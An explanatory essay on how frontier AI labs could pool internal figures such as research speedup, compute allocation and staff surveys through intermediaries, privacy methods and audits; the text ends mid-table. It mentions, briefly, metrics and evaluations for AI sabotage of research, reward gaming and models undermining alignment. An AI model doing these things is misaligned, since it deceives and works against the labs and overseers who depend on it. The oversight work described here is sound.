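# Sharing frontier AI labs' internal metrics without revealing competitive secrets

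## What labs measure and what a rival could learn from it

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Outsiders want figures that these labs hold about their own work, including how much AI speeds up their research, how they divide their computing power (compute), and how often their AI systems misbehave on the job. A competitor could exploit some of these figures, and labs keep most of them private. Statisticians, cryptographers and regulators have developed methods for rival organisations to pool confidential numbers and share a total or an average without revealing any one organisation's number. How well these methods would work for AI labs depends on what the labs would report and whom each lab wants to keep it from.

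### Why anyone wants the figures

Much of the demand concerns AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI's role could range from minor help, such as suggesting hypotheses, to teams of agents carrying out the whole sequence. Current practice lies in between. According to the *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026, agents at AI companies now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

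AISI points out that this kind of automation could feed on itself, since a better model can do more of the work that leads to the next one. If this loop ever runs with no human in it, it is usually called recursive self-improvement. Governments care mainly about the pace. AISI warns that accelerating development could outpace the ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that risks now emerge during development, so a check at release comes late.

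In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for AI company staff, officials and academics. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that the participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected the automation of AI research to compound, with each improvement bringing the next one sooner. The other expected progress to stall on whatever AI cannot do. The second view follows Amdahl's law, from computer science. If a fifth of the work stays at human speed, infinitely fast AI on the rest makes the whole process only five times faster. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data would quickly end the argument, because the first group can dismiss a slowdown as a passing bottleneck and the second can dismiss rapid progress as the easy part. They still think better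 figures would give a much clearer picture.

Lab managers also need the figures to judge whether human review is keeping up with the volume of AI-written work and whether to spend more on oversight. Public benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, do not answer these questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, acknowledges that benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The number people most want is the research speedup, which is how many times faster a lab's research goes with AI help than without it.

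### What outsiders get now

Toner and colleagues found that empirical information about AI research automation is "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". They give several reasons. Labs have little incentive to spend money collecting the information. The information they do collect may be sensitive, since the way a lab builds AI into its research can be part of its competitive edge. Labs may also release information selectively to support a story that attracts investment. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, do little to make this information available.

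Labs have published more since then. Anthropic's essay included internal data, such as an eightfold rise in the code its engineers ship per quarter. In September 2026 two leading labs made separate disclosures within a single week, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI is now building its own successor*. Yet a month later, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described a report on self-improving AI as a "rare look". Even with more disclosures, as long as each lab chooses what to measure and when to publish, nobody can add up the numbers or be sure that they include the unflattering ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore calls for standard indicators, such as the share of a fixed set of research engineering tasks that AI agents complete, and for reporting standards that preserve privacy.

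### Fourteen metrics and how sensitive they are

An indicator here is any internal figure a lab could report. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen, which they call metrics, and sort them by how a lab would obtain them. They rate each one's sensitivity and give a sentence or two of reasoning, so the ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements.

| Source of the figure | Metric | Sensitivity | What disclosure could cost a lab |
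|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on AI research tasks | Low | Little; labs with strong scores publish them anyway |
| Experiments | Scores of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Low to moderate | Weaker marketing claims, or public alarm |
| Experiments | Share of staged sabotage attempts that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Details of specific lines of attack |
| Experiments | Scores on tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage or gaming the reward | Low to moderate | Damage to its products' reputation |
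| Experiments | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed performance | Low to moderate | Evidence that it lags |
| Surveys | Staff reports of AI use and productivity gains | Low | Little; the answers are subjective |
| Surveys | AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | High | Its decision-making and strategy |
| Operations | How researchers divide their time | Low to moderate | Priorities and weaknesses, if the categories are fine |
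| Operations | Defects in AI-generated research output | Moderate to high | Evidence of poor oversight |
| Operations | Incidents in which AI tried to subvert real research work | Moderate to high | Customers' confidence; specific vulnerabilities |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Salaries and research strategy |
| Organisation | Division of compute among activities | High | Its resources and research productivity |
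| Organisation | Share of research spending that goes to compute | Moderate | The basic structure of its spending |
| Organisation | List of actions that AI may take, and the approval each needs | Moderate to high | Security practices and weak points |

The more useful metrics tend to be more sensitive. Staff surveys are easy to share because the answers are subjective, which also makes them weak evidence. Test scores are easy to share because benchmarks are somewhat removed from real research. How a lab spends its compute and whether its managers act on AI advice bear much more directly on automation, and Chan and colleagues rate both metrics high for sensitivity.

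A rival also learns less from coarser information. Chan and colleagues expect the compute efficiency metric to be less sensitive if reported for the whole industry, and high-level summaries of AI permissions to be safer than full lists. The three cases below show how much a rival can still learn from coarse information.

The first metric is how a lab divides its compute among activities such as pre-training (the long initial training run that produces a new model), later training stages, experiments, the lab's own use of its models, and service to customers. If a lab reports that pre-training rose from 10% to 35% of its compute in one quarter, and outsiders estimate that it runs about 400,000 chips, a rival can infer that about 100,000 more chips have gone into a new model. The rival would learn this months before any announcement and could adjust its own training plans and release dates.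 Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, name early knowledge of a new pre-training run as a risk of disclosing this metric. They also warn that a visible shift of compute towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own automation. One of their remedies is to publish only normalised or high-level figures, but the percentages in this example are already normalised, and a rival can still convert them into chip counts using the outside estimate.

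Chan and colleagues rate the percentage of research and development spending that goes to compute as only moderate, but a rival that can estimate the rest of that budget can turn the percentage into dollars. Headcount is partly visible on LinkedIn, as Chan and colleagues point out, and competitors who hire from the same pool know roughly what people earn. If a lab's staff and other non-compute costs are $1.5 billion and it reports 80%, its compute costs are four times as large, or $6 billion. If the percentage rises to 85% the next year and the other costs stay the same, compute costs have risen to $8.5 billion. So a moderate rating seems right for the percentage alone, but too low if the lab reports it every year and rivals can combine it with public information.

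Data on AI involvement in high-stakes decisions could reveal a different sort of secret, namely how a lab uses its own models. The proposed survey covers decisions such as launching a training run or dividing compute among teams, and records whether AI drew up the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant change. A competitor that learned another lab regularly follows AI advice on dividing compute would know that the method works well enough for people with a great deal at stake, and could skip much of the trial and error. Charnock and colleagues warn that any detailed account of how labs use their models could also expose a workflow or alert rivals to a new use. An average over several labs would protect this kind of secret fairly well, since it would not show which lab had found the method or for which decision.

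### Keeping a figure from whom?

A lab may worry about the body that collects its figures as well as about its rivals. This body might be an auditor, an industry association or a public agency. Its employees could leak a figure, intruders could steal it, or the body could later use it in ways the lab never agreed to. What this body sees can differ widely from what the public sees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. In November, METR published a further assessment that put the pace of progress at Anthropic at about twice its earlier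 rate. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the content.

Government is a separate concern from rivals. Chan and colleagues think that companies might understate how far automation has gone for fear of government intervention. Ordinary confidentiality does not help with that fear when the government itself receives the data. Charnock and colleagues similarly say that private disclosure can spare a lab public embarrassment but cannot stop a regulator from finding its practices inadequate.

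A lab that has told investors AI is transforming its research would not want to publish a modest measured speedup. The general public might react to reports of AI systems sabotaging experiments, to researchers' salaries, or to evidence that AI now does better without human colleagues. Attackers can read whatever the public reads, so publishing lists of permissions or descriptions of safeguards could help them. A result such as a fourfold speedup would please investors but alarm a regulator, so a lab has reasons both to overstate and to understate it.

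Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. They propose this for AI involvement in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the division of compute, and the share of spending that goes to compute, a list that includes both of the metrics they rate high. Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers, with detailed reports for government and general ones for the public. Charnock and colleagues would similarly send sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. Aggregates could reveal less than either scheme, because labs could compute the total without showing their individual entries even to the government.

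### Input privacy and output privacy

The United Nations (2023) guide to privacy-enhancing technologies, written for national statistical offices, distinguishes two protections, both of which matter when labs pool their figures. Input privacy keeps each lab's figure hidden from the other labs during the calculation. Output privacy prevents anyone from working out a lab's figure from the published total or average.

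Suppose two labs want to know their average research speedup. Lab A's is 2 and Lab B's is 4. They use a method that hides each lab's figure and announces only the average, 3. Lab A can double the average and subtract its own 2 to get Lab B's exact figure. The method gives the labs complete input privacy but no output privacy from each other. A member of the public, who knows neither figure, could not work out Lab B's.

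Four mechanisms could carry labs' figures to outsiders, and they differ in which of these protections they offer:

- A trusted intermediary is a body outside the labs that sees each lab's figure and releases only what the labs agreed to.
- Secure aggregation uses cryptography to compute a total while every contributor's figure stays hidden; a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs only approved code and can prove which code it ran, pursues the same end through hardware.
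- Differential privacy adds random noise to a result, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one contributor can change what gets published.
- In a confidential filing, a lab reports its figure to a regulator, and the law keeps the report from the public and from rivals.

Secure aggregation provides input privacy but doesn't prevent the subtraction that exposed Lab B. Differential privacy provides output privacy, but someone must still collect the figures and add the noise. The United Nations guide counts a trusted third party as a form of input privacy because contributors can't see each other's figures. Under a stricter definition, nobody may see a contributor's figure, so neither an intermediary nor a regulator who opens the file provides input or output privacy by itself.

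## Whether the figures are comparable and true

All four mechanisms use the figures as the labs report them. The average will be meaningless if the labs measured different things, even if an intermediary calculates it correctly and cryptography hides the individual figures perfectly. Suppose AI makes research 1.8 times faster at each of three labs. Lab A reports that each engineer produces 8 times as much code, Lab B reports its staff's guess that research is 4 times faster, and Lab C reports the actual 1.8. The average is 4.6. If Lab A adopts Lab C's method a year later, the average falls to about 2.5, and readers will conclude that automation has declined, although the speedup hasn't changed at any lab. Privacy makes the mistake harder to catch, because people who see only the average can't tell that the labs measured different things.

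These numbers are plausible. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic alone published figures of 8 and 4, along with a judgment that the true speedup was still below 2.

### The numbers labs have published

The 8 and the 4 come from Anthropic's June essay. The judgment comes from its public August 2026 Risk Report, which Benzinga covered in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026). The one detailed outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

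| Source and period | Figure | What it counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | 8 times | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 2024 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 4 times | Output, as the median of 130 research staff estimated it | The same people with no AI models |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Less than 2 times | Speed of AI research, as the company judged it | The same research without AI |
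| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | Share of AI research and development that Claude, its model, led | All such work at the company |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.1 | Running time of AI agents, in eight-hour days | One human workday |
| OpenAI, first half of 2026 | Over half | Tasks in which a person had to step in | Successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours |
| METR, October 2026 | 1.9 times | Growth of Anthropic's scores on a blend of benchmarks | Growth from March 2024 to October 2025 |

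Only the 4 and the "less than 2" compare work with AI to work without it, and they differ by a factor of at least two.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. The essay also uses two baselines, first comparing the company's engineers with the years 2021 to 2025 and later with 2024 alone. Code per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and climbed during 2025, so the rise can't be exactly eightfold against both. Figures for the share of code that Claude writes differ too. Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code, while the essay gives over 80% of the lines that reach the company's main codebase. Neither share shows how much faster engineers work. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that even 90% AI-written code would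 leave engineers less than twice as productive, since much of the extra code has little value. Models have improved a great deal since, but the reasoning still holds.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 measures how long agents run. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, spread over many agents at once, including agents that other agents launched. Time spent on a dead end counts as much as time spent on a breakthrough. The "researchers" counted include people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and the data cover most but not all agent use. The median researcher uses over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the heaviest tenth use over $7,000. OpenAI does not present any of this as a speedup, and warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures.

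Even success rates aren't comparable across the two companies. Anthropic counts a coding session as successful if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. By that rule, it reports a 76% success rate on its most open-ended tasks in May 2026. OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a person stepped in, and over half of its successful 4-to-8-hour tasks involve an intervention. Many of OpenAI's successes would be failures under Anthropic's rule. Both companies use an AI system to judge success.

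Anthropic's figure for how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads has the same weakness. According to the company, Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, under human supervision, and the ratings came from the company's own models. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reasonably puts the verb in quotation marks, since another lab might draw the line between leading and assisting elsewhere. A share of the work is also a poor guide to speed if AI changes what work gets done. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cites the fixes as work that would not otherwise have been done, so they raise AI's share of the total without bringing the next model four years closer.

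METR's figure of 1.9 measures the results of research, not the labour behind them. It comes from benchmarks with clear answers, and METR's wording covers only "well-specified tasks". The estimate is also rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis methods, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

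### From faster coding to faster research

To calculate a research speedup, divide the time that a piece of research would take without AI by the time it takes with AI. Amdahl's law gives the result when AI speeds up only part of the work. Let p be the share of research time that the affected part takes without AI, and let s be how many times faster AI makes that part. Then

research speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

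If coding takes half of research time and AI makes it 8 times faster, the speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8.

| Coding's share of research time | Coding 4 times faster | Coding 8 times faster | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

Anthropic's 8 and its "less than 2" can both be right if coding took less than about 57% of research time, because setting the formula equal to 2 with s at 8 gives p = 4/7. If coding took a larger share, the figures would contradict each other. Anthropic's essay does not give p.

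The share also has to date from before AI arrived. In the example above, coding shrinks from 50% of the original time to about 6%, which is 11% of the new, shorter total. A lab that surveyed its researchers today, found that they spend 11% of their time on coding, and used that figure in the formula would get a speedup of 1.1 instead of 1.8. This mistake gets easier to make every year, because the only evidence of the old shares is people's memories and whatever time records the lab kept.

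The formula treats research as a fixed list of tasks for people. Research also needs compute for experiments, and staff who work faster still wait for chips. Anthropic estimated in its published analysis that AI would double overall progress through this channel only if staff became roughly ten times more productive than it had observed, a gain of about 40 times instead of 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up each person's work about 5 times would be enough.

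A simple economic model illustrates the disagreement. Suppose compute stays fixed and the pace of progress is proportional to the speed of labour raised to some power a. If a 5-fold labour speedup doubles the pace, a is about 0.43. If doubling takes a 40-fold speedup, a is about 0.19. The staff's median estimate of a 4-fold speedup would then make progress 1.8 times faster in the first case and 1.3 times faster in the second. The same survey answer could therefore place a lab just short of a doubling or far from it. Labs that want to pool their figures would do better to report labour speedup and compute separately and let one outside body apply the same conversion to all of them.

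### What a common definition has to fix

Labs would have to agree on the baseline, whose time counts, which tasks count, and how good the output must be.

A speedup can be measured against work with no AI or against work at some earlier date. Anthropic's threshold for extra safeguards refers to "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", wording that appears in *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong. METR compared Anthropic's pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when staff already had AI tools. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration since then. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1. Without that added help the lab would have run at 1.2, so the gain from AI since the earlier period would be 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Against a baseline with no AI, the speedup must be higher if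 the earlier tools helped at all. So "about twice as fast" and "not yet twice as fast" measure different things, and people quoting either of them rarely mention the baseline.

Which staff a figure covers can matter just as much. If a lab's 200 engineers get 4 times as much done with AI and its 800 other research staff get 1.2 times as much done, the lab could report 4 for the engineers or 1.76 as the average over everyone. Anthropic's code figure covers engineers, its poll covers research teams, and OpenAI's denominator covers its whole research organisation.

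A usable list of tasks already exists. In June 2026 Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that the entries in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of tasks in about 1,000 occupations, are far too broad for this purpose. The closest occupation to an AI researcher lists tasks such as "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Their alternative, as Envisioning summarises it, has six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate), with finer categories below them. OpenAI has already used their list to sort what its agents write, and found that work in every category grew between January and August 2026 while high-level planning remained a minimal part.

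That is a promising start, but OpenAI sorted the volume of AI output, and calculating a speedup requires human hours. With hours for each phase, the bottleneck formula can be extended by dividing each phase's share of the original time by its speedup, adding the results, and taking one over the total. The shares and speedups below are invented.

| Phase | Share of time without AI | Times faster with AI | Time still needed |
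|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what to work on | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Design experiments | 15% | 1.5 | 10% |
| Build code and datasets | 35% | 8 | 4.4% |
| Run training and tests | 15% | 2 | 7.5% |
| Analyse results | 15% | 2 | 7.5% |
| Communicate findings | 10% | 1.5 | 6.7% |

The work now takes 46% of the original time, so research is 2.2 times faster. A lab that counted only building and running would report a speedup of 4.2 from the same data. The table also shows that making the building phase instant would raise the overall speedup only to 2.4, while doubling the speed of deciding would raise it slightly higher.

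Quality is the hardest of these to measure. Suppose an AI writes in one hour a change that used to take a person eight, but one change in four later needs eight hours of human repair. The average change then takes three hours, so the speedup is 2.7 instead of 8. By Anthropic's account, many of its staff thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, so the size of this correction changed within months. A definition could require labs to count review and repair time, which they can log, instead of scoring quality directly. This would still miss defects that nobody has found yet.

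### Why a lab might shade its number

A lab can follow a perfect definition and still report a false figure. The reasons to overstate are mostly commercial. Investors pay for growth, and BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* notes that Anthropic published its June essay shortly after registering confidentially for a stock market listing. Strong test results also help a lab recruit, and Chan and colleagues warn that labs may leave out weak ones. OpenAI quickly put its 3.1 figure to commercial use, repeating it without the research post's caveats in *The work now within reach*, a piece about how customers spend more as they find more value.

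Rules, including a company's own, create pressure in the other direction. Anthropic's policy requires extra safeguards if research speed doubles, which gives the company a reason to find that it hasn't. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

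This isn't evidence of bad faith. The private estimate was also below 2, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. The company also admitted publicly that it was less confident in its judgment than before, because its tests no longer registered improvements. But a reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was some distance off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but that they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

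Pooling removes most of the commercial reason to exaggerate, because no lab can advertise its own figure if the public sees only an average. Fear of regulation is still a reason to underreport, because a low average protects every lab in the pool. In a pool of five, a lab that reports a speedup of 1 instead of 3 lowers the average by 0.4, and nobody can trace the drop to that lab. Pooled figures are therefore more likely than figures that labs publish under their own names to be too low. A median is less sensitive to one false report. If the true speedups are 1.5, 1.8, 2, 2.5 and 3, and the fastest lab reports 1, the average drops from 2.2 to 1.8 but the median only from 2 to 1.8. If two labs underreported this way, the median would still shift a good deal.

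### Staff are poor judges of their own speed

Honest labs can be wrong too, especially when they rely on surveys. For its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It had few other useful tests left because the model had already reached the top of most of them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, goes through the survey question by question.

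The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so even if all the respondents chose it, each could have put the chance at 45%. Respondents could see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model had reached a danger level in Anthropic's safety policy. The key question was in a table about abilities that the company did not expect to see. Five of the 16 respondents at first gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic followed up by direct message with only those five, and four of them then switched to the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic nevertheless reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, which, as METR put it, counted a missing response as a negative one.

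METR had no reason to think that the follow-up messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though the survey alone would not have persuaded it. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use without any credible sign that it was automating research.

Part of METR's scepticism comes from experiments that compared developers' estimates of how much AI helped them with its measured effect. In a randomised trial published in July 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer with AI. The slowdown is out of date because the tools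 of early 2025 are long obsolete, but it still matters that skilled people got the direction of the effect wrong on work they had just finished.

METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, used newer tools and found signs of a real gain. Developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, although the margin of error for both groups included zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because the data left out the tasks where AI helps most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

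Any figure that compares work with and without AI becomes much harder to verify as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them and people remember less about what that was like. Anthropic asked 130 staff to imagine producing the same kind of work with no AI models. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat below their median answer of 4, and cites METR's research as one reason.

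### Four ways to check

Outsiders could write and run one survey for every lab. Chan and colleagues recommend that third parties design the surveys on productivity and on high-stakes decisions. A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog makes a similar suggestion, because labs may not know what to ask or may have no time to think about it. METR's criticisms of the Anthropic survey cover most of what the design would need. Respondents should be able to give any percentage, or at least choose an option such as "below 1%". The wording should be neutral, and the report should state how long each person had used the model. The sample should also be larger, since the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is up to 25 percentage points either way with 16 random respondents and under 9 with 130. An outside body could also keep managers from learning who answered what, and record a missing answer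 as missing. These changes would not remove the bias that METR's trials found, since staff at every lab may overrate AI in the same way. They would at least make the bias similar from lab to lab, so trends and comparisons would be more reliable than the absolute figures.

Compute and headcount provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. If AI is taking over research, Chan and colleagues expect compute to shift towards the lab's own use of its models, compute's share of spending to rise, and perhaps the number of researchers to fall. A lab that reported a fourfold speedup with none of these changes would need to explain why. The same data help to separate AI's contribution from that of money. Suppose a lab's progress doubles in a year in which its research staff grows by 20% and its experimental compute by 50%. If labour and compute matter equally, the extra inputs account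 for a factor of √(1.2 × 1.5), or about 1.3. That leaves a factor of about 1.5 for AI and everything else, which is too little to support a claim that AI alone made the lab 4 times faster.

METR did something like this at Anthropic, where it reviewed benchmark, compute, staffing and usage data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. However, METR (2026) noted in July that progress becomes visible only once a finished model has the new abilities, so the check always comes late. Growth in compute can also make it hard to tell what caused a change. OpenAI found that its researchers were running more experiments than ever, but its compute had grown significantly too. These numbers still come from the lab, although payrolls and chip invoices are harder to distort than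 an opinion.

Sealed commitments deal with the worry that a lab might rewrite its figures once it knows which ones are convenient. They rely on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file or find a second file that produces the same string.

1. It writes down its figure, the definition it used and the records behind it, and adds a long random number.
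2. It computes the hash and hands the string to an outside body, or simply publishes it.
3. A year or two later, an auditor receives the original file, recomputes the hash and checks that the strings match.
4. The auditor compares the figure with the records, and with what the lab told the public or the pool at the time.

The random number is essential because without it, a rival who knew that the file contained only a speedup between 1.0 and 10.0 could hash all 91 possibilities and see which one matched. The delay also helps, because competitors learn much less from a two-year-old division of compute than from the current one.

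A commitment only proves that the file hasn't changed. A lab can seal a false number, so it should seal the underlying records as well. Cryptography lets the auditor open a random sample of them while the rest stay hidden. If 5% of a lab's records are false, a sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 1% are false, the chance drops to about 45%. If one report in ten is audited, the penalty for a false one has to be more than ten times what the lab gained from it to deter the lab. Deterrence is hardest when an understatement lets a lab avoid a pause in development, since the gain might be enormous and the audit would come after the lab had used the extra time.

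Records also can't show that a manager hinted at the right answer before a survey, or that the lab quietly moved its least automated team out of the sample. Employees would know, and they need protection if they report it. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 itself, but this would not clearly cover reporting an understated speedup figure. US securities law protects people who report that a company has misled its investors, so it works better against exaggerated figures than against an understated one in a confidential report to a regulator. A scheme for pooling figures could close the gap by requiring labs that join to protect anyone who reports a false entry. Employees would also need somewhere to report, because posting the true number online would expose the secret that the scheme is meant to protect. They could take the number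 to a body that already holds the lab's sealed file and can check it against that file.

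## Trusted intermediaries

An outside body that keeps sealed files and takes reports from lab employees would already be a trusted intermediary, and it needs no special mathematics. Its staff can also notice that one lab counted lines of code while another polled its engineers, and ask for the number again. Encryption and random noise can't provide this check. But the labs have to give the intermediary the figures they want to hide, and everyone else has to trust its results.

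### METR's pilot, step by step

The fullest trial of this in AI took place in early 2026, when METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR was studying the risks of companies using AI agents internally, not collecting figures to average, but the steps would be much the same for pooling research speedups. The previous November, METR (2025) had set out its plan to assess each company as a whole, using information requested from it, and then combine the results into one public assessment of the industry. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) explains how the process went.

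1. METR made an agreement with each company. Under some earlier arrangements METR had to submit its evaluation reports for approval, but these agreements gave no company the right to approve the industry-wide report.
2. METR collected non-public information about what each company's best models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.
3. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.
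4. METR wrote a private report for each company.
5. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
6. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. It made minor edits in response, but had told them that the draft was a notice and not a request for approval.

The assessment covered the month to 16 March, and the public report came out in May. METR was forming a judgement, so it could weigh a company's vague answer against its own tests of the model. An intermediary averaging figures from several labs couldn't do that, so it would need a stricter process. It would have to send every lab the same form, with the same baseline and the same rule about whose time counts, and keep asking until the answers matched the definitions.

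Labs also need to know how an intermediary will handle their information. METR (2026) described its precautions in February. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives every unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see that model's output. Its policy also lists easy mistakes, such as putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting room's display, or confirming that METR does *not* have access to something. If staff deny having access to three labs' models and decline to comment on a fourth, the listener can infer that they have access to that one, so staff have to refuse every such question in the same way.

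### What the companies could hold back

METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of its information. It could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it calls subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says that it depends on good working relationships with them and that this shaped both the pilot's design and its smaller decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

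Silent exit would do the most damage to a pooled figure. Suppose four labs have research speedups of 1.5, 1.8, 2 and 4, for an average of 2.3. If the lab with a speedup of 4 drops out because it is worried about regulation, the intermediary can truthfully publish an average of 1.8 for the participating labs. That lab gets the benefit of underreporting without lying. An intermediary could prevent this by publishing the list of invited labs before collecting any data, then stating how many answered each question. But some labs might refuse to join on those terms, and METR offered the silent exit partly to protect its relationships with the companies.

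Anonymising a detail doesn't hide its source very well when only four companies take part. If a report refers to "one company", the public has four candidates, but each of the other participants can rule itself out, leaving three. A participant that knows from job interviews or news reports that the description doesn't fit two of those three can identify the company.

### Evaluators who work inside the labs

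In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, an idea he compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

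Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged "employee level" access too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The projects are narrower than Anthropic's arrangement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts by models to undermine their own or their successors' alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

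NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's safety programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agreed but welcomed the programme because its partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to create it.

| Arrangement | What the company may remove | Power over publication | What assessors may say about the limits |
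|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Any of its own non-public information | No veto, but it could leave silently before approving its material | Any redaction that METR judged highly relevant |
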